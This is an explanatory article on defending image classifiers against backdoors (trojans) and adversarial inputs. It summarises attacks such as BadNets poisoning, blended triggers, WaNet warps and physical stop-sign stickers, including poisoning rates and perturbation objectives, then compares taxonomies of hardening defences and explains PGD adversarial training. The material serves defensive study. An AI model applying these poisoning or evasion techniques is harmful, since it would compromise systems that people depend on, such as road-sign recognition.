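# Model hardening against trojans and adversarial inputs: how defences are classified and compared

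## Two threats, three kinds of defence, and how defences are scored

Model hardening is a family of defences that make a neural network more resistant to attack by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, or the training that sets them. These defences address two threats. A trojan, often called a "backdoor" in the literature, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker or phrase. An adversarial input is one that an attacker alters at the time of use to make an unmodified model err. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and clean or screen the inputs. Surveys often list these alongside hardening defences.

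Road-sign recognition is a good example because researchers have attacked it with both trojans and adversarial inputs, using the same sign and getting nearly the same result.

### One stop sign, two attacks

A road-sign classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". Its developer collects correctly labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Training is expensive, so many developers hire a contractor to do it or download a trained network.

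Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) acted as the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of U.S. stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The yellow square is the trigger, and the relabelled copies are the poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, a rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

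The resulting network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs made up most of the difference in the average. A customer who judges the delivered model by its average accuracy on their own photographs would therefore accept it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

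Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a stop sign without touching anyone's training. They took an honestly trained classifier, *f*, and searched for an alteration δ to the image *x* that would push the output towards a label *y*\* of their choice. In its simplest form the search minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

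where the first term penalises large alterations and J measures how far the network's output is from the attacker's label. A moving car photographs a sign from many distances and angles, so they averaged J over many such views. They also confined δ to patches that resemble graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The outcome was a handful of black and white stickers. With these on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the attacker's label for every photograph taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

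Gu and colleagues attacked a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, while Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers, which receive a cropped image. Eykholt and colleagues also cite experiments in which the detectors of the time resisted altered signs, but later attacks worked on detectors too.

The two threats differ in what the attacker solves for. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, define a trojan by two conditions on the network: f(x) = y for a clean image, and f(B(x)) = c(y) for the same image after the function B has inserted the trigger, where c(y) is the label the attacker wants. The attacker chooses B freely and then finds weights that satisfy both conditions. With an adversarial input, the weights are fixed, and the attacker has to find a perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify the input. A trojan trigger can therefore be any yellow square, while an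 adversarial sticker has to be computed for the purpose. Gu and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

The two threats overlap somewhat. A universal perturbation is a single small alteration that causes errors on most images, even when the model has no trojan. It behaves much like a trigger, though nobody planted it.

### Who controls what

A threat model specifies what the attacker and the defender can control, what they know and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the things an attacker might control: the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, the source code, and access to submit queries. It also includes a more limited attacker, who can supply training examples but not choose their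 labels. According to the taxonomy, trojan poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the trigger has to be planted in the training data and then shown to the model in an input. The attack with graffiti stickers on a sign requires control only of the input.

The dishonest contractor has far more power than that minimum, since he also runs the training and hands over the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider on a data-collection team who slips a few examples into a face-recognition training set without knowing the model or the rest of the data. With 115 poisoned images in a set of about 600,000 (a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02%), the model identified more than 80% of triggered faces as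 the person the attacker had chosen.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, which is separate from what they control. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has little or none, and typically just submits inputs and reads the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box. Eykholt and colleagues worked white-box, arguing that a determined attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model and that defences should face strong opponents. Lack of access also protects a system less than one might hope, because an attacker can compute an adversarial input on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one, or probe the real one directly. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

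*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on trojan defences, applies the same terms to the defender, whose access limits which defences it can use. A company that rents a sign classifier over the internet can submit photographs and read labels but cannot change the weights, so it cannot harden the model. A company that downloads the network can change the weights but may never see the training data that contained the poisoned examples.

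### Triggers, labels and the standard test attacks

The yellow square is a patch trigger: it covers a small region and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. Whole-image triggers spread the change over every pixel. Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture *k* (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) into the photograph *x* by the formula

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

with α between 0 and 1. A small α makes the cartoon hard to notice in the training set. At the time of use the attacker can afford a larger one, and the attack succeeds more often as α rises. The drawback is physical, since nobody can blend a cartoon into an entire street scene, and Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary spectacles as a trigger for that reason.

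Nguyen and Tran used a fixed, slight, smooth warp of the image as their trigger, with no added picture. With ordinary training, the networks picked up pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing detection method caught them. So Nguyen and Tran added training images with random other warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond only to the chosen warp. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the network classified 98.97% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 98.78% of images with the chosen warp. They chose this design because earlier defences commonly assumed the trigger was a patch. A defence that searches for a small patch may do very well against yellow squares for a reason that does not apply to warps.

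Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels, as Gu and colleagues did, and anyone who looks through the training set may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats these as the two broad families of attack. Clean-label poisoning suits settings where someone else does the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus software labels them.

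A backdoor attack is harder to carry out when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Suppose the attacker puts yellow squares only on real speed-limit signs. The network can already recognise those signs by their ordinary features, so training tends to give the square little weight. When *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested this kind of attack, even 25% poisoning pushed its success rate past 50% for only one class. The attacker can get around this by making small changes to the poisoned images so that their ordinary features become hard to learn from and the trigger becomes the easier cue.

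Clean-label poisoning also limits the poisoning rate. The attacker can poison only images of the target class, which make up 1% of the data in a dataset with 100 equal classes. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to test clean-label and dirty-label attacks at matching rates.

Tests of defences often use three trojan attacks, all usually dirty-label. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, Blended adds the faint overlay used by Chen and colleagues, and WaNet warps the image. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets and Blended were the most frequently used attacks and that 1% and 5% were the most common poisoning rates. Both rates are far above the 0.02% that was enough for Chen and colleagues, though on a different task.

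| Attack | Change to the image | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | Small patch | Training data, training process, weights, later input | Everything about the model, as its trainer |
| Blended (Chen and colleagues) | Faint picture over the whole image | A few added training examples, later input | Neither the model nor the other training data |
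| WaNet (Nguyen and Tran) | Slight warp of the whole image | Training data, training process, weights, later input | Everything about the model, as its trainer |
| Graffiti stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Stickers computed for an honest model | The physical sign only | The model's architecture and weights |

### Three kinds of defence

A defender can change the model, change the input, or raise an alarm.

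Changing the model means training it differently or editing it afterwards, so the deployed weights are different. The developer might add correctly labelled photographs of altered stop signs to the training set, or retrain a suspect network until the yellow square loses its effect. Input preprocessing keeps the weights the same and alters each photograph before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing or blurring it, to try to destroy whatever the attacker added. Detection checks whether a photograph, a training example or a whole network is compromised but doesn't repair it, so someone still has to act on the result.

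Only the first of these hardens the model in the sense of changing its weights. Usage varies, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual of a widely used software library, also counts preprocessing as hardening.

### Counting successes

Suppose a developer tests a sign classifier on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it labels 900 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The developer then puts the yellow square on 200 stop signs, and the classifier labels 180 of them as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate is also 90%.

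Now the developer applies a defence and repeats the second test. This time the network classifies 10 of the 200 as speed-limit signs, 60 as warning signs and 130 as stop signs. The attack success rate has dropped to 5%, but the car would miss 70 of the 200 stop signs, because the rate counts only the output the attacker wanted. The rate also depends on the test set and the confidence threshold. If the test set includes real speed-limit signs with a square on them, attacks on a clean network will appear to succeed. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only when the network's confidence was above 0.85, so their rates would be higher with a lower threshold.

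The usual measure for adversarial inputs is robust accuracy. The developer takes the 1,000 ordinary photographs and attacks each one with the strongest method available, subject to a limit such as "no pixel may change by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255". If the classifier still labels 450 correctly, its robust accuracy is 45% within that limit. A stronger attack can only lower this figure, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that appeared to work against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. The score also covers only attacks within the limit. The graffiti stickers change a few regions of the sign drastically, so a good score under a small per-pixel limit is no evidence that the classifier can withstand them.

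Detectors are scored by a different pair of numbers, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose 100 photographs carry the trigger and 900 don't, and a detector flags 95 of the first group and 45 of the second. Its true-positive rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so neither is much use alone. Even together, they can make a detector look better than it is when triggers are rare. If only 10 photographs in 10,000 carry a trigger, the same detector will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. When a detector judges whole networks, the rates count networks instead of photographs, so at a 5% false-positive rate, a developer who discards every flagged model throws away one sound model in twenty.

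These measures cannot be converted into one another. A defence can easily get a low attack success rate by ruining the classifier. A network that labels every photograph "warning sign" never produces the "speed-limit sign" label an attacker wants, so the rate should be reported with clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of trojan defences at AI conferences reported attack success rate, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. The papers also used different attacks, datasets and poisoning rates. A table that lists a percentage each for a retrained network, a blurring filter and an alarm may therefore not compare them on the same basis.

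## What toolkits, catalogues and surveys mean by model hardening

Sources differ on which defences count as model hardening. Compressing an image before it reaches the network counts as hardening in a widely used software library but has a separate entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI. If a city required the supplier of a road-sign classifier to harden the model, whether compression met that requirement would depend on the definition used. Researchers who study trojans also disagree about whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further, is hardening or removal.

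### A library that counts preprocessing as hardening

Nicolae and colleagues built the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library, at IBM. They divide defences against adversarial inputs into model hardening and runtime detection, and list four approaches under hardening. Developers can add adversarial inputs with correct labels to the training data (adversarial training), add a term to the training objective that discourages fragile solutions (regularisation), or change the network's architecture. The fourth approach, and the only one that leaves the model's weights unchanged, is to preprocess the input, for example with a random transformation or one that discards detail.

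The body of the manual describes detection as the alternative to hardening, which is the safer reading. The abstract is less clear. Its list after the phrase "model hardening with approaches such as" includes preprocessing, adversarial training data and runtime detection, so a reader could take detection to be a kind of hardening.

The design of the software probably explains why preprocessing was classed as hardening. An ART user wraps a trained network in a classifier object and lists the defences it should apply in sequence. If θ stands for the weights and T for JPEG compression, the bare network computes f_θ(x) and the wrapped one computes f_θ(T(x)), but the user calls both in the same way. An attacker who can only submit photographs also deals with a single function from photographs to labels, and cannot directly see whether the developer changed θ or added T. For both the user and the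 attacker, adding compression therefore amounts to changing the model. The manual's chapter on defences covers nine methods, including adversarial training, and six of them transform the input, so a definition limited to weights would have excluded most of the nine.

In ART, model hardening does not cover trojans. Nicolae and colleagues treat poisoning as a separate threat, and the defences they describe for it detect and filter malicious training data.

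### MITRE's catalogue entry

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and of mitigations for them. Each mitigation's entry lists the techniques it is meant to counter. The scope of the entry for hardening, AML.M0003, has changed over time.

An earlier version of MITRE's entry was called "Model Hardening" and defined the term as the use of techniques that make models robust to adversarial inputs. Its two examples were adversarial training and network distillation. In distillation, the developer trains one network on labelled photographs, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. For a photograph labelled only "stop", the second network might learn to output 92% "stop" and 6% "speed limit".

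In the July 2026 release, the entry is called "Predictive AI Model Hardening". It covers designing and training predictive models, such as classifiers, so that they keep working when they receive adversarial inputs, including physical ones like the graffiti stickers. MITRE now gives four examples: adversarial training, robust architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness methods, which come with a mathematical proof that some attacks cannot succeed. Compression and denoising are in a separate entry on input restoration, and detecting adversarial inputs has its own entry. A supplier who only compressed the photographs would therefore have hardened the model by Nicolae and colleagues' definition but not by MITRE's.

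MITRE's entry covers trojans only in part. The earlier version listed two attack techniques, and the July 2026 version lists eight: evading a model, eroding its integrity, crafting adversarial data, and the five sub-techniques of crafting adversarial data. One of the five is inserting a backdoor trigger into an input, as Gu and colleagues did when they stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign. The entry does not list poisoning the training data or manipulating the model, which are the techniques that plant a trojan.

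MITRE lists model hardening as a mitigation for triggers, but the listing is weak evidence that hardening stops them. MITRE gives the same one-line reason for crafting adversarial data and for all five of its sub-techniques, which is that hardened models are more robust to adversarial inputs. That reason fits the sub-techniques that search for an input that a network without a trojan will get wrong. It fits trojans less well, because a trojaned network has learned to respond to the trigger, and training it to withstand other changes may leave that response in place. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of defences for image classifiers, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) illustrate how one kind of robustness can mislead by noting that adversarial training works against adversarial inputs but may not work against trojans planted by poisoning. MITRE's catalogue addresses trojans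 more directly in its entries on cleaning the training data, testing a model for triggers, and restricting who can modify models and data.

The word "predictive" in the new title also excludes language models. In 2025, Google used "model hardening" for adversarial fine-tuning of its Gemini language models. In MITRE's current scheme, that work would probably come under "Generative AI Model Alignment", which covers training or fine-tuning a generative model to follow values or policies, including security policies. MITRE separates this work from adversarial training of a sign classifier because the models are of different kinds, although the operation is much the same.

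### Hardening and removal in research on trojans

Researchers who work on trojans often need a word for repairing a network that may already contain one. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, present a defence against trojans whose triggers alter nearly the whole image, and they begin by sorting existing defences:

- scanning a model to find out whether it has a trojan
- certifying that the output for a particular input can be trusted
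- detecting triggers in inputs
- removing a trojan by retraining or by pruning, which means deleting neurons
- hardening a model through a special form of adversarial training

They then place their own method under both removal and hardening.

They separate removal from hardening by what the defender has to find in the network. Removal methods usually look for the part that a trojan has compromised, such as a group of neurons with unusually sensitive weights, and repair or delete it. A network without a trojan may have no such part, so these methods may have nothing to repair. Hardening can still be applied because networks without trojans have weaknesses that behave like them, which Tao and colleagues call "natural backdoors". In one example, they took an ordinary image classifier in which nobody had planted a trojan and computed a change that mostly shifted the colour tones of a photograph.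 The change made the classifier label 96% of the test images of one kind of fish as a bird. Their hardening method generates such changes and trains the network to resist them. It aims to increase class distance, the size of the smallest common change that moves most samples of one class into another.

The distinction between removal and hardening is hard to maintain for methods that find a trigger and then retrain the network. Neural Cleanse searches for an exceptionally small trigger that sends images of other classes to a target class, then uses it to retrain the network. MOTH uses the Neural Cleanse search to generate two triggers for a pair of classes, one in each direction, and trains the network on images that carry them. Tao and colleagues count Neural Cleanse as removal and MOTH as hardening, although the training steps of these two earlier methods are very similar. MOTH works through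 pairs of classes whether or not anyone has attacked the model, while Neural Cleanse, as a removal method, looks for a trigger that stands out.

If a company finds that a small yellow square makes a downloaded sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, it usually doesn't know whether the square is a planted trigger or exploits a weakness that arose in ordinary training. It would retrain the network the same way in either case. Tao and colleagues decline to distinguish natural from planted weaknesses in their work because scanners often mistake one for the other.

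Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) use "hardening" more loosely in *HAMLOCK*. They designed an attack that splits a trojan between a network and the chip that runs it, and tested it against four groups of defences. Three of the groups detect trojaned models or triggered inputs. They describe the fourth as hardening the model, and it consists of fine-tuning, fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning) and a more elaborate fine-tuning method. Tao and colleagues list fine-pruning as removal. The two papers also classify Neural Cleanse differently. Amgain and colleagues list it as a detector because they use it only to decide whether a model has a trojan. Their description of hardening is a passing one in a paper about an attack, so it shows how some researchers use the word but isn't a considered taxonomy. Still, a reader who searches for results on "hardening" will find fine-pruning in one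 paper and miss it in the other.

### Schemes that do without the word

Surveys have to place hundreds of methods, and some avoid the problem by classifying them on other grounds. Wu and colleagues use the stage of a model's life at which the defender acts. They chose this because surveys of different attacks had used such different categories that nobody could easily compare defences across them. Their five stages also determine what the defender has to work with:

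1. Before training, the defender chooses the architecture and can filter the training data.
2. During training, the defender controls the objective and the training algorithm.
3. After training, the defender has a finished model that may contain a trojan, and perhaps a small set of clean data.
4. At deployment, the model is on a device in compressed form, and the main danger is an attacker who alters the stored weights.
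5. At inference, when the model is in use, the defender controls only the inputs.

A company can use this list to rule out methods it cannot apply. One that rents its sign classifier can use only fifth-stage methods, while one that downloads the network can also use third-stage methods. However, the stages do not group hardening methods together. Robust architectures, adversarial training and trojan removal all produce a more resistant network, but Wu and colleagues put them at the first, second and third stages respectively. The third stage also includes methods that only detect whether a model has a trojan.

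Wu and colleagues also record each technique's input and output, which is more useful for this purpose. Adversarial training takes a dataset and an architecture and returns a model. Trojan removal takes a model and returns a model. Denoising takes an input and returns a cleaned input, and detection returns a verdict. Sorting the techniques by output gives nearly the same groups as dividing them into those that change the model, change the input or raise an alarm.

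Abad and colleagues review only trojan defences and classify each one by four properties. The first is its stage, which is before, during or after training. The second is its domain, meaning whether it examines inputs, the network's internal features or its parameters. The third is whether it runs online, while the system is in use, or offline. The fourth is its task, which can be detecting malicious training samples, detecting a trojan in a model, or removing one. Fine-tuning a downloaded network on clean photographs is an offline removal method that acts on parameters after training. A filter that checks each photograph for a trigger also comes after training, but it is online and acts on inputs. Wu and colleagues would separate such defences with an inference stage, which Abad and colleagues lack, so they use the online/offline distinction instead.

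Classifying a defence by four properties describes it more fully than a single label does. The properties allow 54 combinations, though many would be empty. The list of tasks still doesn't cover every defence. Abad and colleagues define removal as taking a trojan out of a trained model after someone has detected it. A training procedure that keeps the network from learning the trigger, without ever identifying it, hardens the model but is neither detection nor removal in that sense.

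The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) starts from attacks and describes the mitigations that correspond to them. This suits readers who know which threat they face. But it doesn't by itself separate mitigations that need access to the model's weights from those that don't, and a method that addresses two threats belongs under both.

The table below shows where six common operations fall in these schemes. Placements with an asterisk are inferred from a scheme's general definitions, and the others are explicit in the scheme. A dash means the operation doesn't clearly fit any of the categories described above.

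| Operation | Nicolae and colleagues | MITRE | Tao and colleagues | Amgain and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening | – | Training stage | – |
| JPEG compression | Hardening | Input restoration | – | – | Inference stage\* | After training, inputs, online\* |
| Distillation | – | Hardening | Removal | – | Training or post-training stage\* | During or after training\* |
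| Clean fine-tuning | – | – | Removal | Hardening | Post-training stage\* | After training, parameters, offline, removal\* |
| Pruning | – | – | Removal | Hardening | Post-training stage\* | After training, parameters, offline, removal\* |
| Finding a trigger, then retraining | – | Model validation, for the search only\* | Removal or hardening | Detection, for the search only | Post-training stage\* | After training, offline, removal\* |

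Several of these sources classify adversarial training, and those that use the word "hardening" all apply it to adversarial training. This is true of no other operation. The distillation row combines two different procedures. MITRE means defensive distillation, which trains a new network to withstand adversarial inputs. Tao and colleagues discuss a method in which a "teacher" network guides a trojaned "student" network until the student loses the trojan.

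### A test: do the deployed weights differ?

A simple test settles most of these cases. Take the network that the developer would have deployed without the defence and compare it with the network actually deployed. If the weights differ because of the defence, the defence hardens the model. In symbols, the three kinds of defence turn the original classifier f_θ(x) into

- hardening: f_θ′(x), with new weights θ′
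- input preprocessing: f_θ(T(x)), with the old weights and a transformed input
- detection: f_θ(x) together with an alarm D(x)

Five of the six operations in the table pass the test. JPEG compression fails when the developer adds it to a finished network. Applying the test does not require judging whether a weakness was planted, so Neural Cleanse with retraining and MOTH get the same result. To use an operation that passes, the defender must be able to change the weights, and does most of the work once, before deployment. The protection is then part of the weights, so a car maker that copies a hardened sign classifier into a new model of car copies the defence too. A compression step is separate from the network, and an engineer who copies only the network will lose it.

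Some defences do both. Suppose a developer adds random noise to the training photographs. When the system is in use, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of each new photograph, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Researchers call the voting procedure randomised smoothing, and the resulting classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f_θ′(x + η) = c) is largest

where η is the random noise and the vote estimates the probability P. Training on noisy photographs changed the weights, so that half is hardening. The vote is not, since the developer could switch it off without touching θ′, or could run it on an ordinary network. A test of the complete system therefore can't show how much the new weights contributed. For that, the tester would have to compare four versions: ordinary and noise-trained weights, each with and without the vote.

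The existing catalogues classify this hybrid awkwardly. Nicolae and colleagues put noise in the training data among the defences and randomised smoothing among the "wrappers", a part of the library for code that goes around a classifier. The test makes the same split. MITRE suggests randomised smoothing as a way to make a model's outputs less informative to attackers who query it to learn about the model or its data, but its hardening entry includes certified robustness methods, of which randomised smoothing is a standard example.

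Whether other borderline methods count as hardening depends on how the developer uses them. A developer who compresses all the training photographs, retrains the network on them, and also compresses each photograph the deployed network receives has combined hardening with preprocessing. A tool that flags poisoned training examples is a detector, but using it to remove those examples before training is hardening, because the deployed weights will differ from those the full dataset would have produced.

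The test should apply only to the model being protected. Some detectors are themselves neural networks, and installing one adds weights to the system but leaves the sign classifier's weights unchanged. An ensemble, in which several networks classify the same photograph and the system combines their answers, is a less clear case. Adding more networks trained as before makes no individual network harder to attack, but training them to make different mistakes changes their weights for the sake of the defence. MITRE avoids the question by giving ensembles a separate entry.

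The test also applies only to defences. Fine-tuning a sign classifier to recognise a new country's signs changes its weights, but nobody would call that hardening. A change of weights doesn't mean that a defence worked, either. MITRE warns that fine-tuning a generative model can remove alignment it learned earlier, so changing the weights to protect a model against one attack could leave it more exposed to another.

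## Hardening by training on generated attacks

Adversarial training hardens a network by attacking it while it trains. At each step, the developer computes altered photographs that the current network tends to get wrong, labels them correctly, and adjusts the weights to fit them. MOTH and DECK apply the same idea to triggers in networks that are already trained.

Defensive distillation, an older form of hardening, uses no generated attacks. Papernot and colleagues published it in 2016 as a defence against adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner responded that year with *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, though MITRE's catalogue still lists the method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues counted distillation among several useful first steps that gave no clear idea of which attacks they would stop.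 They therefore began by specifying the attacks a network should withstand.

### Attacking and training in turn

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the network's output for an image x is from the correct label y. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, and E is the average over images. The maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the minimum represents the developer's search for weights that keep the harm from those changes small. S is often defined as all changes that shift each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

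Nobody can try every change in S, so Mądry and colleagues search it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this gives the direction, brighter or darker, that would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a fixed distance α in that direction.
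4. Bring any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered image, with its correct label, with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_now, y)) )

where Π is the return to the limit in step 4. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with a step of 2 levels and a limit of 8. A pixel with an original brightness of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. When the same photograph comes up again later in training, the weights have changed, so the search starts afresh.

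Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, even though new weights may have a different worst alteration. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that following the gradient at the worst alteration lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, and PGD finds the worst alteration only approximately. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

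The method also depends on PGD finding alterations that are close to the worst possible. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few images. The searches ended at many different alterations, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it cannot rule out a rare, much worse alteration that is hard to reach.

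A weak search can make the training useless. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes one large step where PGD takes several small ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on its output with a large limit, the networks learned to handle that narrow family of alterations but had no resistance to PGD.

With seven rounds of attack, the stronger search raises the number of gradient computations per weight update from one in ordinary training to eight. For five small networks that Tao and colleagues trained for their work on DECK, ordinary training took 46 minutes on average and adversarial training took 498.

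### A worked example

Suppose a simple sign classifier measures two features of a photograph, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. A positive score means "stop". With weights (2, −1), a photograph of a stop sign with features (0.5, 0.3) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.7.

An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.25. Lowering the first feature reduces the score by 2 per unit, and raising the second reduces it by 1 per unit, so the attacker does both. The features become (0.25, 0.55) and the score becomes 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. The attack lowers the score by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, slightly more than the margin, so the answer flips. One step finds the worst change exactly, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so PGD takes several small steps.

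The developer now trains on (0.25, 0.55) with the label "stop", and does the same for other photographs. Suppose this eventually moves the weights to (1.5, 0). The original photograph then scores 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The attacker can lower this by at most 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which leaves 0.375, so the model's answer does not change.

The clean margin rose only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.75, but the possible damage halved. In general, an attacker who can change each feature by ε can lower the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Adversarial training therefore tends to drop a feature when an attacker could use it to subtract more from the score than it adds.

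### The allowed set decides what the network learns

The new weights are safe only against the changes in S. An attacker who could lower the first feature by 0.6 would subtract 0.9 from the score and flip the answer again. Trained networks behave similarly. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits with changes slightly larger than those it was trained against, its accuracy dropped sharply.

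A developer cannot fix this by making S as large as possible, because S should contain only changes that leave the right answer recognisable. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. A larger S is also harder to train for. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a mid-sized network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8 levels had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at that limit. Separate networks trained and tested at 16 and 32 levels reached 22.29% and 11.48%.

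The kind of change used in training matters as well as its size, since a small per-pixel limit excludes bright stickers. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that a planted patch trigger still worked every time after training with a per-pixel limit of 12 levels, while training on small spatial distortions of the image nearly eliminated its effect.

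### Why accuracy on ordinary images falls

Suppose another photograph of a stop sign has features (−0.1, −0.4). The old weights give it a score of 0.2, which is correct, but the new weights give it −0.15, which is wrong. The second feature helped classify this photograph, but adversarial training dropped it because an attacker could reverse it too easily. When there is no attacker, this classifier is less accurate than before, with no benefit in return.

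Mądry and colleagues give a related reason, which is that robust classification needs a larger network. A straight boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but if the network must also correctly classify every point in a small box around each example, the boundary has to bend around the boxes. In their experiments, very small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Their large CIFAR-10 network did learn when trained against PGD, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training.

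That network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An attack very similar to the one used in training could therefore still fool the network on nearly half the photographs it otherwise classified correctly.

### Results up to 2026

Image classifiers have become much more robust since 2017, but they are still far from secure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the usual limit of 8 levels. An attacker could therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the photographs it had classified correctly. The networks date from 2018 to 2024, so more recent ones may do better.

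Bunzel was mainly interested in how much accuracy on clean inputs a network loses when it is hardened. Papers on robustness seldom report this loss because they don't include an ordinary network for comparison. The table gives the average results. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Dataset and limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost against a similar ordinary network |
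|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 over the whole image (root of summed squares) | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column is approximate because, for about half the networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 losses grow slightly. Bunzel also compares each network with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which raises the average loss for the first row to about 12 points. That figure is less informative about adversarial training because some of the gap comes from better architectures.

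Two of the networks were exceptions to this loss, outperforming their ordinary counterparts on clean images by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Both differences are small, and one could easily reflect an imperfect match between designs.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Adversarial training computes a separate alteration for each photograph. A natural trojan is a single transformation that makes a network with standard training on clean data misclassify most photographs, although a person would still put them in their original class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) systematically studies these weaknesses.

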